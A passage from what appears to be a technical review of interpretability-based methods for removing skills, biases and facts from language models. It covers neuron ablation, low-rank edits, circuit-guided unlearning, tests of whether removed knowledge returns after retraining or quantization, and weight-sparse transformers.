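On stereotype prompts, ablation mostly moved probability to the neutral word, which is roughly the desired result. On factual prompts, the model had always preferred the right gender, but after losing 50 neurons it failed to do so about 10% of the time. Veloso and Schütze conclude that bias and factual gender are severely entangled. There is also some separation, since the stereotyped answer lost 20.6 points and the factual answer lost 11.6. Even so, sometimes getting the gender of "woman" wrong is a serious flaw to introduce for a partial reduction in bias.

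The reduction in bias also didn't carry over to StereoSet, an older test of stereotypes, where the probability of the stereotyped answer fell only from 65.3% to 62.6%. That drop isn't statistically significant, but the sample had only 104 sentences, so a small real effect is possible. On this evidence, the ablation harmed factual knowledge more reliably than it reduced bias on a different test.

Veloso and Schütze ablated only the neurons that appear on the stereotype list and on no other list, but this was not enough to change the model's final answers. Li and Subramani had a similar result for most tasks when they ablated the components unique to one task's circuit.

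A further experiment on Olmo suggests that some of the apparent reduction in bias comes from damage to grammar. Veloso and Schütze ablated five neurons and looked at the model's ten most likely next words on prompts where a pronoun should follow a stereotype. The number of personal pronouns in these lists fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The model was less likely to write any pronoun, so it was also less likely to write a biased one.

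### Adjusting a neuron or blocking an answer

If one neuron serves several skills, deleting it will harm all of them. Li, Sun and Weng therefore tried changing a neuron's value only when the model seems to be using the unwanted skill. Their method, Neuron Adjust, records each neuron's input to its activation function on both the forget set and the retain set, and fits a normal distribution to each. While the model runs, it checks which distribution the current value fits better. If the value looks more like the forget set, the method usually replaces it with

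new value = retain mean − retain SD × (value − forget mean) / forget SD

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on code and 0 on maths, with an SD of 1 on both, and its current value is 2.5. This is half an SD above the code average, so the method would replace it with −0.5, half an SD below the maths average. It does so with a probability equal to the forget set's share of the two likelihoods, here about 95%. A value near 0 would stay as it is.

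This avoided the collapse that selective pruning caused when Li, Sun and Weng removed Python and kept maths. But because the method treats each neuron separately, related skills still interfered with one another. The researchers could make Llama-3-8B forget English, Spanish or Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also substantially damaged at least one other language.

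Their second method, Key Space Detection, records the activations of all the neurons in an MLP block on the forget set and defines a box around them. The box extends a chosen number of standard deviations from each neuron's average. In the last block of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 standard deviations contained nearly all the maths questions, and a box of 20 still contained no coding questions. If the activations for a new prompt fall inside the box, the system stops and prints "Your query is not valid."

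For most of the skills Li, Sun and Weng tested, Key Space Detection lowered the score on the target skill by more than 80% and scores on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since they ran each experiment three times and reported the best run. The method has an advantage over pruning because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged on any prompt outside the box.

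This method leaves the skill in the model. A filter might be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The box may also miss unusual questions, because a prompt gets through if even one neuron is outside its range. So although this method has some of the best scores, it provides little evidence about whether a skill can be removed from a transformer.

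### Small edits across many weights

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, start from the view that skills don't occupy whole neurons or heads. They look instead for a small change, spread across many weight matrices, that disables a skill. Their edits are LoRA adapters, like those that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on emoticons. Each adapter changes a matrix W to

W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank, α is a scaling constant (here 16), A reads r directions from the input, and B writes r directions to the output. Fu and colleagues use a rank of 2. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the edit has only 8,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4 million weights in the matrix itself.

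The adapters are trained to shrink the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. Three penalties limit side effects. One applies to any output the adapters produce on ordinary text, and the other two keep the adapters' weights small and sparse.

SCALPEL's low-rank edits to at most ten components of Llama-3.2-1B lowered accuracy on five tasks by 20 to 43 percentage points. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed within 0.1 of its original value of 11.1. The largest drop was on indirect object identification (IOI), where eight other methods lowered accuracy by 18 to 38 points but raised perplexity to between 19.7 and 210. Those methods only choose components, and Fu and colleagues then corrupted the chosen components with random noise. Only SCALPEL was trained to avoid side effects, so the comparison doesn't show that low-rank edits are better than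 deleting units. A mask over neurons, trained with the same goals, would be a fairer comparison.

A second set of experiments removed 24 skills one at a time from the instruction-tuned version of the model. Average accuracy on the target skill fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, with very uneven results:

| Skill removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average score on all skills after |
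|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 11.1 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.2 | 0.480 |
| Common sense reasoning | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 0.415 |
| Analogical reasoning | 79.5% | 75.0% | 11.4 | 0.507 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.0 | 0.519 |

Before any edits, perplexity was 11.1 and the average score across all skills was 0.497. Most of the tests had only a few dozen questions, so small changes such as those for analogies and spatial reasoning could easily be noise.

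The 0% score in mathematics may mean that the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones but now prefers the wrong ones. Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the wrong alternative, so a model that had forgotten arithmetic should still be right about half the time. Unless the two probabilities are exactly tied, a model that scores 0% prefers the wrong answer every time, and it can't do that reliably without distinguishing it from the right one. The training goal allows this, since the loss as written keeps falling after the gap between the right and wrong answers reaches zero. In one IOI example, the right name's lead over the wrong one went from 0.312 to −0.224.

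The average over all skills is also a weak test of collateral damage. With 24 skills, completely losing one that started at 0.5 would lower the average by only 0.02. The average falls by 0.025 across these experiments, which looks harmless but could include the complete loss of a closely related skill.

Fu and colleagues also take their results as evidence that each skill occupies only a few directions in the weights, because adapters of rank 8 removed no more than adapters of rank 2 on any of the five original tasks. But a rank-8 adapter can make any edit that a rank-2 adapter can, so where it did worse, the training must be the cause. The experiment shows that a small edit can lower accuracy a great deal, but not that the edit contains the whole skill.

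### Letting a person choose

All these methods need data that separate what should be removed from what should stay. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) addresses a case where no such data were available. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of a language model to tell nurses from professors based on short biographies. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. A forget-to-retain ratio would be useless here because gender and profession always change together.

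Marks and colleagues traced the sparse autoencoder features that the classifier relied on. A person then read examples of text where each feature was active and judged whether the feature was relevant to the profession. After the researchers ablated the features judged irrelevant, such as those for gendered words, the classifier relied much less on gender and became more accurate on biographies where gender no longer predicted profession.

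This avoids the problem that Veloso and Schütze found, but mainly because the classifier performs only one task. That task doesn't require linking "she" to women, so deleting factual gender along with the stereotype does no harm. In a general language model, the same deletion would probably impair the use of pronouns. The approach also requires a person to be able to tell what a feature does, which is easier for features that respond to gendered words than for features with several uses.

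### What counts as removed

The studies use such different measures that their headline numbers can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Evidence of removal | Evidence of collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Davies and Nadeau | Higher loss on toxic posts, less toxic completions | Loss on web text, alone and after toxic text |
| Pochinkov and Schoots | Lower next-token accuracy on code, fewer toxic completions | Accuracy and perplexity on general text, MMLU |
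| Li, Sun and Weng | Lower score on the skill, with blocked answers counting as failures | Scores on other skills, MMLU |
| Fu and colleagues | Right answer no longer more likely than a wrong one | Perplexity, average score on 24 skills |
| Veloso and Schütze | Lower probability of the stereotyped answer | Accuracy on factual gender |
| Marks and colleagues | Classifier relies less on gender | Accuracy at identifying the profession |

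A model that produces gibberish would score well on almost every measure of removal in the table, and one that refuses or reverses its answers would score well on some. These outcomes need separate checks. Researchers could treat below-chance accuracy on a multiple-choice test as a warning sign. For a toxicity test, they could report how many completions are fluent as well as how many are toxic.

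Tests for collateral damage are most useful when they cover behaviour similar to the behaviour being removed. In the GPT-2 experiment, Li, Davies and Nadeau found the harm from fine-tuning only when they tested ordinary text that followed toxic text. Ablating neurons in Llama seemed partly successful until Veloso and Schütze tested factual gender. General measures such as perplexity and MMLU could have missed both problems. Deleting parts of a model can also damage its safety behaviour, so engineers should test that too after any edit.

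A low score on the target task with little damage elsewhere does not show exactly what the model has lost. Pochinkov and Schoots note that their pruning may have removed knowledge of programming, or only the ability to handle text formatted like code. One way to find out would be to test the same knowledge in another form, for example by asking the model to describe in plain English what a short program does.

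## Does the behaviour stay removed?

An edited model can fail at a task because the units or weights that produced the behaviour no longer do so (deletion), or because they still work but something else in the model blocks or overrides the result (suppression). Both can give the same scores on the prompts used to make the edit, and differ only when someone rephrases a question, trains the model further or compresses its weights.

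Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, provide a clear case of suppression. They add small networks to the last few layers to scale down selected activations when a prompt seems to concern the unwanted topic. They leave the model's own weights unchanged, so the added networks can be bypassed, like Li, Sun and Weng's filter. On prompts designed to draw out the hidden knowledge, recall was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best alternative. They conclude that the knowledge is "gone, not merely harder to reach", but the result shows only that the suppression works well against prompting.

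### Four tests for leftover knowledge

Most of the relevant tests come from machine unlearning, the field that tries to remove particular knowledge from trained models.

| Test | What researchers do | Sign that the knowledge survives |
|---|---|---|
| Other formats | Ask for the same fact in new words or as a multiple-choice question | The model answers correctly in the new format |
| Probes | Train a simple classifier to read retained facts from the activations, then try it on removed facts | The classifier reads the removed facts too |
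| Retraining | Train the edited model on some removed facts and test it on others | The untrained facts also return |
| Compression | Store each weight with fewer bits | The old answers return |

The retraining test depends on leaving some facts out of the retraining data. Relearning the facts in that data shows only that the model can learn. If the model also recovers the omitted facts, and they could not be inferred from the rest, it must have kept some trace of them.

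A positive probe result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. Further training might still reconnect that information to the output. A model that passes all four tests may still fail a stronger version of one of them. The ideal comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but retraining a large model is far too expensive.

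### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether the effects of pruning last. They used small models fine-tuned to find and label names in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they respond to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the pruned models on the labelling task.

Pruning DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, reduced its F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy, where 1 is perfect) from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised the score to 0.915. Neurons in earlier layers took over much of what later layers had done, and many of them had responded to related concepts before the pruning.

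This result shows that pruning doesn't stop a model from relearning a behaviour. It is weaker evidence that anything survived the pruning, because the retraining data included the labels for place names. The original fine-tuning also took only three passes, so the pruned model didn't relearn much faster than the intact one had learned. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking may not have identified the neurons that mattered most.

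### Editing where the model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues asked in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024; ICML 2025) whether the location of an edit affects how well it lasts. They built on earlier research that divides factual recall into two stages. In the first, fact lookup, MLP blocks in fairly early layers respond to an athlete's name by adding the athlete's sport to the residual stream. In the second, attribute extraction, later heads and MLP blocks carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

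Methods such as attribution patching score a component by its effect on the final output. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour extraction, and in most of their tests these methods did. Editing extraction can leave the sport in the residual stream, where the components that handle another question format can still read it. Editing lookup keeps the sport out of the stream, and because different question formats share this step, one edit can stop the model from recalling the sport in all of them.

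To find the components that look up sports facts, they trained a probe on the activations after each layer and chose the MLP blocks in the layers where the probe's accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact, a collection of more varied facts, has too many possible answers to train a probe, so they used path patching to find the components that directly affect the answer, and then looked for MLP blocks that act through those components.

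Guo and colleagues then trained only the chosen components, with extra loss terms to preserve performance on other facts and ordinary text. The table shows accuracy after they tried to make models forget which athletes play basketball. Causal tracing is another output-based method.

| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Other sports facts | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
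| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The first row shows why testing a single format isn't enough. Training the components picked by attribution patching removed the answer completely on the original prompt, but the model still gave it on three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Lookup edits carried over much better, but so did edits to the whole model, which didn't require knowing where the facts were.

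A model could also pass the basketball test by never answering "basketball", because that is the answer to every fact to forget and to no fact to keep. The harder task was to change the sport of 16 or 64 chosen athletes without changing other players of the same sports. On multiple-choice questions, lookup edits produced the new answer more often than edits to any other choice of components, by more than 40%. When the researchers instead reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, the choice of components made little difference. On CounterFact, lookup edits carried over best to multiple-choice questions and changed slightly fewer similar facts by mistake.

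Guo and colleagues split the athletes whose facts had been edited into two halves, retrained the model on the true sports of one half, and tested it on the other. The model recovered as much as 63% of the held-back facts after causal-tracing edits, and about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would get about a third right, so 20% is consistent with no real recovery. But edits to the whole model or to random components also resisted retraining fairly well, so most of the contrast is between lookup edits and edits chosen by output-based methods such as causal tracing.

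The retraining results for the other tasks were not very informative. On CounterFact, no edited model regained more than 7% accuracy, regardless of how the edit's location was chosen. After the whole-sport edits, retraining brought everything back, but a model that relearns that half the group play basketball can reasonably apply the same answer to the rest.

The probes gave similar results. They could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited with output-based methods, and they were least accurate after lookup edits. Part of this difference is expected, because an edit to a late layer cannot change the activations in earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, editing the whole model or random MLP blocks reduced probe accuracy about as much as lookup edits did.

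In a variation closer to ablation, Guo and colleagues trained a mask that sets some weights to zero instead of adjusting them. Masks on the output-based components stopped the basketball answers in the original format with fewer deletions, but only masks on the lookup components also stopped them in multiple-choice questions. An engineer who chose the smallest mask that worked in the original format would therefore have chosen the less durable one.

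### Sorting a circuit with logic

Even a well-placed edit may affect components that other tasks need. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to separate the components that only the unwanted behaviour uses from the shared ones. They use Edge Pruning to trace one circuit on the forget set and another on the retain set, then patch in both directions to find out whether each node works as an AND gate or an OR gate. They call the nodes neurons, but define them as MLP blocks and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads.

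Each node gets a value, 1 for "keep" or 0 for "edit". CLUE translates the two circuits into logical formulas, Φ_f for forgetting and Φ_r for retaining, and asks a solver to satisfy

Φ_f ∧ Φ_r ∧ ¬output_f ∧ output_r

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so the forget circuit has to fail while the retain circuit keeps working. Two invented cases with nodes A, B and C show what the solver does:

| Unwanted behaviour needs | Wanted behaviour needs | Solution |
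|---|---|---|
| A and B | B and C | Edit A, keep B and C |
| A or B | B and C | Edit A, keep C, no consistent value for B |

In the second case, B alone can produce the unwanted behaviour, so it has to change, but the wanted behaviour also needs it. CLUE calls B a conflict neuron. CLUE trains the forget-only nodes on the forget set alone, then trains the conflict nodes on both the forget and retain sets.

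Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. With cybersecurity as the target and film-review sentiment as the skill to keep, only 3.7% of nodes were forget-only and 44.2% were in conflict. When the skill to keep was working out what a pronoun refers to, the shares were 15.7% and 32.3%. These results suggest that it would be difficult to remove one skill without affecting the other, though the method exaggerates the conflict. When several nodes simply add their contributions, CLUE treats them as an OR gate in the forget circuit and an AND gate in the retain circuit, so any of these nodes that are in both circuits have to change for one task and stay the same for the other.

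CLUE usually did better than the other methods in the comparison, but in the sentiment experiment it changed about 58% of the model's parameters. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 55.5% to 26.7%, close to guessing, and accuracy on sentiment rose because the training included it. But the average score on seven unrelated tests fell from 62.4% to 38.8%. The training also teaches the model a replacement response to the unwanted prompts, so the behaviour may well be suppressed rather than removed. The main experiments don't test whether retraining or compression brings it back.

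### Predicting which facts will resist

Some facts resist removal more than others, whatever the method. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, try to predict this from a fact's circuit. They first search for examples that a simple unlearning method removes easily and examples that it fails to remove, and trace a reference circuit for each group in the original model. A new example's difficulty is

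CUD = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

where s_E and s_H are the similarities of its circuit to the easy and hard references. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, which is on the easy side.

They tested the score on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They measured unlearning success from 0 to 100 by how little the model's answers resembled the originals. Across four unlearning methods, average success was 57.8 on the standard forget set, 61.1 on a set chosen to be easy and 43.7 on a set chosen to be hard. Removing the hard set also damaged retained knowledge slightly more. Circuits for easy examples relied more on MLP blocks in early and middle layers. Circuits for hard examples were more spread out and had more connections in late layers and directly to the output.

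The score can help decide which removals need the most testing. It isn't fully independent of unlearning, because finding the reference examples requires running an unlearning method. It also predicts only whether the answers change. An example could be easy to suppress and still return after retraining, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the deletion will last.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model before release by rounding its weights, a step called quantization. NF4, a common 4-bit format, rounds each weight to one of only 16 levels, which are scaled to fit the surrounding weights. Rounding can undo an edit if the edited weight and the original round to the same level.

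Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that most unlearning methods are vulnerable to this because they spread small changes over billions of weights. They estimate the largest average change per weight that keeps the loss on retained data from rising by more than ε:

largest change ≈ √(2ε / nF)

Here n is the number of edited weights, and F measures how sensitive the retained predictions are to them. If an edit covers all 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, with ε = 0.02 and F = 1, the limit is about 0.000002. The smallest gap between NF4 levels in the model's MLP weights is about 0.00084, which is 380 times the limit. Some small changes will still survive because a few weights lie next to a rounding boundary.

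The paper's own method, MANSU, uses EAP-IG to choose ten MLP blocks and trains only those, avoiding the weights that matter most to the retain set. It then enlarges any change smaller than the rounding gap. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology questions. Gradient ascent trains the whole model to do worse on the forget set, NPO and SimNPO train it to avoid its original answers, and LUNAR steers its activations towards a refusal.

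| Method | Biology accuracy | After 4-bit rounding | MMLU | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | | 60.3% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% | 0.52 |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% | 0.85 |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 1.43 |
| LUNAR | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% | 0.04 |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% | 1.14 |

Rounding reversed only a little of the forgetting. The largest recovery in the main results was 13 points, for SimNPO on cybersecurity questions in another model, Qwen-3-8B. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that reported recoveries of up to 83%. The forgetting produced by MANSU persisted after rounding in both models and on every dataset. But on biology in Llama, NPO, which doesn't use a circuit, came within about three points of MANSU on every accuracy measure in the table. MANSU also lowered accuracy on the biology questions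 in the retain set from 76.3% to 52.3%, although Sadhu and colleagues had set a 2-point limit on such losses.

The formula is at best a rough guide. MANSU changes about 3.2% of the weights by at least the rounding gap. According to the formula, that should raise the loss on retained data by about 90, which is enough to destroy the model. But MMLU fell by only 3 points.

Pruning largely avoids the problem because NF4 represents zero exactly, so a deleted weight stays at zero. Pruning could still fail the other three tests.

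The last column of the table is an attempt to detect deletion directly. Circuit attribution divergence (CAD) compares the attribution scores of a circuit's edges before and after the edit:

CAD = (sum of the absolute changes in score) / (sum of the absolute original scores)

If two edges score 0.6 and 0.4 before the edit and 0.1 each afterwards, CAD is 0.8. Sadhu and colleagues take a value near 0 to mean that the circuit is intact and a value near 1 or above to mean that it has been dismantled, provided that activations outside the circuit have changed little. The condition matters because a badly damaged model can also have a high CAD, as with SimNPO, which has the highest CAD in the table.

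Attribution scores depend on gradients that pass through every later layer. If an edit near the output made the answer insensitive to everything before it, all the earlier scores would fall to zero and CAD would be 1, even if the earlier layers still contained the knowledge. A high CAD could therefore result from late suppression rather than deletion, so a probe would be a useful check.

### Does finding the location help?

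Hase and colleagues (2023) challenged the idea behind all these methods. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding as no causal link between an edit's success and whether it targeted the parameters that localisation methods pick. If that holds generally, tracing a circuit is little help in choosing what to edit.

Guo and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their output-based choices of what to edit often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. They reply that the objection applies to those methods and not to localisation in general, because editing the lookup components gave more durable results. The multiple-choice results for individual athletes support this well. The retraining results support it less, since they come from one task, where edits without any localisation were almost as durable. Finding the lookup components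 also took manual analysis of a kind of fact that researchers already understood, and it is unclear how to do the same for a behaviour such as deception.

Sadhu and colleagues also claim to rebut the objection by replacing MANSU's circuit with a random one of the same size. Biology accuracy then fell to 50.0% instead of 43.0%, MMLU dropped to 47.0%, and CAD fell from 1.14 to 0.74. The CAD comparison is nearly circular, since CAD measures change in the circuit that only the full method edits. The other differences come from a single random circuit. They are also hard to trust because MMLU dropped almost as far, to 47.1%, when the researchers kept MANSU's circuit and only skipped the final enlargement of the changes. Skipping that step should keep the model closer to the original, so something else may have differed between the runs.

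A fair test requires knowing where a model stores the knowledge. To arrange this, Boglioni and colleagues trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers applied a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the same attacks.

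This suggests a possible explanation for Hase and colleagues' result, which is that location matters a great deal but current methods for finding it are too inaccurate to help. But Boglioni and colleagues chose where to store the details before training. An ordinary model may spread a fact over weights that also serve many other purposes, in which case no location would allow a clean removal.

How cleanly unwanted knowledge can be removed seems to depend on how much the model mixes it with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models in which the unwanted knowledge was more separate from the rest lost less of what they should have retained for the same amount of forgetting.

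## Training models so that a behaviour can be removed

Ordinary training rewards good predictions regardless of how the model computes them, so a trained model may have no separable module for a given task. This could be one reason why deleting a task's components so often harms other tasks. Some researchers have therefore changed the training so that a behaviour ends up in a small or known set of weights that could later be deleted.

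### Why a penalty on weights can separate tasks

One simple change is to penalise the model for having large weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested this on a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, small enough to examine every weight. It isn't a transformer. It takes two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and learns to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time. Training minimises

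average loss on the five tasks + l × sum over weight matrices of the average |w|^γ

where l sets the strength of the penalty and γ its shape. With γ = 1, the penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is. A weight that contributes little therefore goes all the way to zero. With γ = 2, the pull fades as the weight shrinks, so many small connections between tasks can survive.

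The researchers estimated how much each weight affected each task, and scored how concentrated these effects were on a single task. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with γ = 1 and l = 5. The first layer stayed much less specialised, perhaps because all five tasks must use the same two numbers. Penalties with γ = 2 produced less specialisation in the deeper layers.

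This supports the idea that limiting connections separates tasks, but separation is easier in this set-up than it would be in a language model. Each task has its own output neurons, so the last layers can easily divide by task, whereas a language model uses one vocabulary for everything. Shi and colleagues also tested each task's weights by keeping them and silencing the rest. The kept weights did their own task much better than the other tasks, as they also did in a tiny transformer. This shows that each task has a path, but not that deleting its weights would stop the full network from doing the task.

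Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, trained small models on children's stories with an extra loss term that measured how well the model predicted text when only its most relevant neurons and heads were on. These models developed more localised circuits for IOI than an ordinary model did, although their activations were less sparse overall.

### Language models with very few weights

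In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

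"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" used 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss, with every other node fixed at its average activation on ordinary code. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or one place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. At any given task loss, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

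The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

These models suit removal better than ordinary transformers because each edge is a single nonzero weight, which an engineer could delete permanently. The two neurons and the attention channels in the string circuit have 41 edges, of which the task uses nine. Deleting only those nine weights would spare the other 32 edges, while deleting the neurons and channels would cut them all. Other circuits are less isolated. For example, the six channels that count nested brackets have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network.

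Gao and colleagues also ran a test that most earlier studies of circuits left out. They ablated only the nodes in the circuit, left the rest of the model running, and found that performance on the task collapsed. Ablating larger circuits did slightly more damage. The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient, at least for these tasks. But they did not measure damage to other tasks. Some of the nodes they examined had the same meaning across all the code and others did not, so the damage to other tasks probably varies from circuit to circuit.

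Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but handle scattered nonzero entries badly. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

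To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit to whether a line of code should end in a colon worked less well. Both edits steer the dense model on a given prompt but don't remove anything from it.

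### Circuits that the full model may not use

A 2026 replication gave reason to doubt that the small circuits describe what the models actually do. In sparse models trained on simple stories, it again found smaller circuits than in a dense model, with a clear difference on two of three tasks. But the same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's. This took about 30 nodes to reach more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since there is no reason for the full model to do the nonsense task, pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do something else.

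Another test used sentences about two people, where the model had to pick the pronoun for the first. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did that, and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender prompts right, so it must have been using the first name.

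This criticism concerns the pruning method and does not settle whether sparse training separates tasks. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues' ablation test is direct evidence that the full model depends on the nodes in their circuits, and so is a prediction they made from the bracket circuit. That circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their circuits do not meet the strictest tests. In early experiments, circuits performed much worse when the deleted nodes took varying values from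 ordinary code instead of a fixed average.

Later work on the same kind of model avoids pruning by studying one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

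| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

A weight that passes is a promising target for deletion, because it has nearly all of its effect on inputs that someone can describe. However, a rule may cover up to half of all tokens, so some of these weights could still be fairly general. Most nonzero weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models, and the study covers only weights in MLP blocks. Its results support the claim that sparse training makes weights more specialised, but they do not resolve the objection that a pruned circuit may misrepresent the way many weights work together.

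### Condensing one behaviour in an existing model

Sparse training rearranges the whole model, which is wasteful if an engineer cares about only one behaviour. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts with an ordinary trained model and fine-tunes it until one chosen behaviour fits into a much smaller circuit. The aim is to keep as few edges as possible, subject to two limits:

accuracy with the kept edges ≥ accuracy with all edges − 0.05

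perplexity on other text ≤ 1.05 × original perplexity

The method works in rounds:

1. Score the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-scoring 30%, so that they carry values from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train a LoRA adapter until the model's predictions through the remaining edges match those of the original model.
4. Keep the cut if both limits hold. Otherwise undo it and try one half the size.

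The adapter learns to match the original model's whole distribution of predictions rather than the right answers. Training on the right answers could make the remaining edges do the task in a new way, and we would then learn little about the original model from the circuit.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, using three random seeds. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, repeating a sequence, and completing a Python function's documentation. In 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model at comparable accuracy. On average it was 8.1 times smaller. The same search without training gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so the improvement comes from changing the weights, not from a better search. The reduction was much larger for IOI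 and repetition (about 18 times each) than for agreement (5.1) and documentation (2.7).

On held-out test data, 91 of the 96 circuits stayed within the 0.05 limit on lost accuracy, and the other five slightly exceeded it. This is good evidence that the circuits are faithful on the task. But the objective doesn't require the rest of the model to fail without the circuit, so removal needed a separate test. The table shows median accuracy before and after cutting either the whole circuit or the same number of random edges.

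| Task | No cut | Circuit cut | Random edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeating a sequence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Cutting the circuit reduced performance on IOI to about the level of guessing between two names, and performance on the other tasks fell even further. Some of this drop may come from the corrupted values, which can push the model towards a wrong answer.

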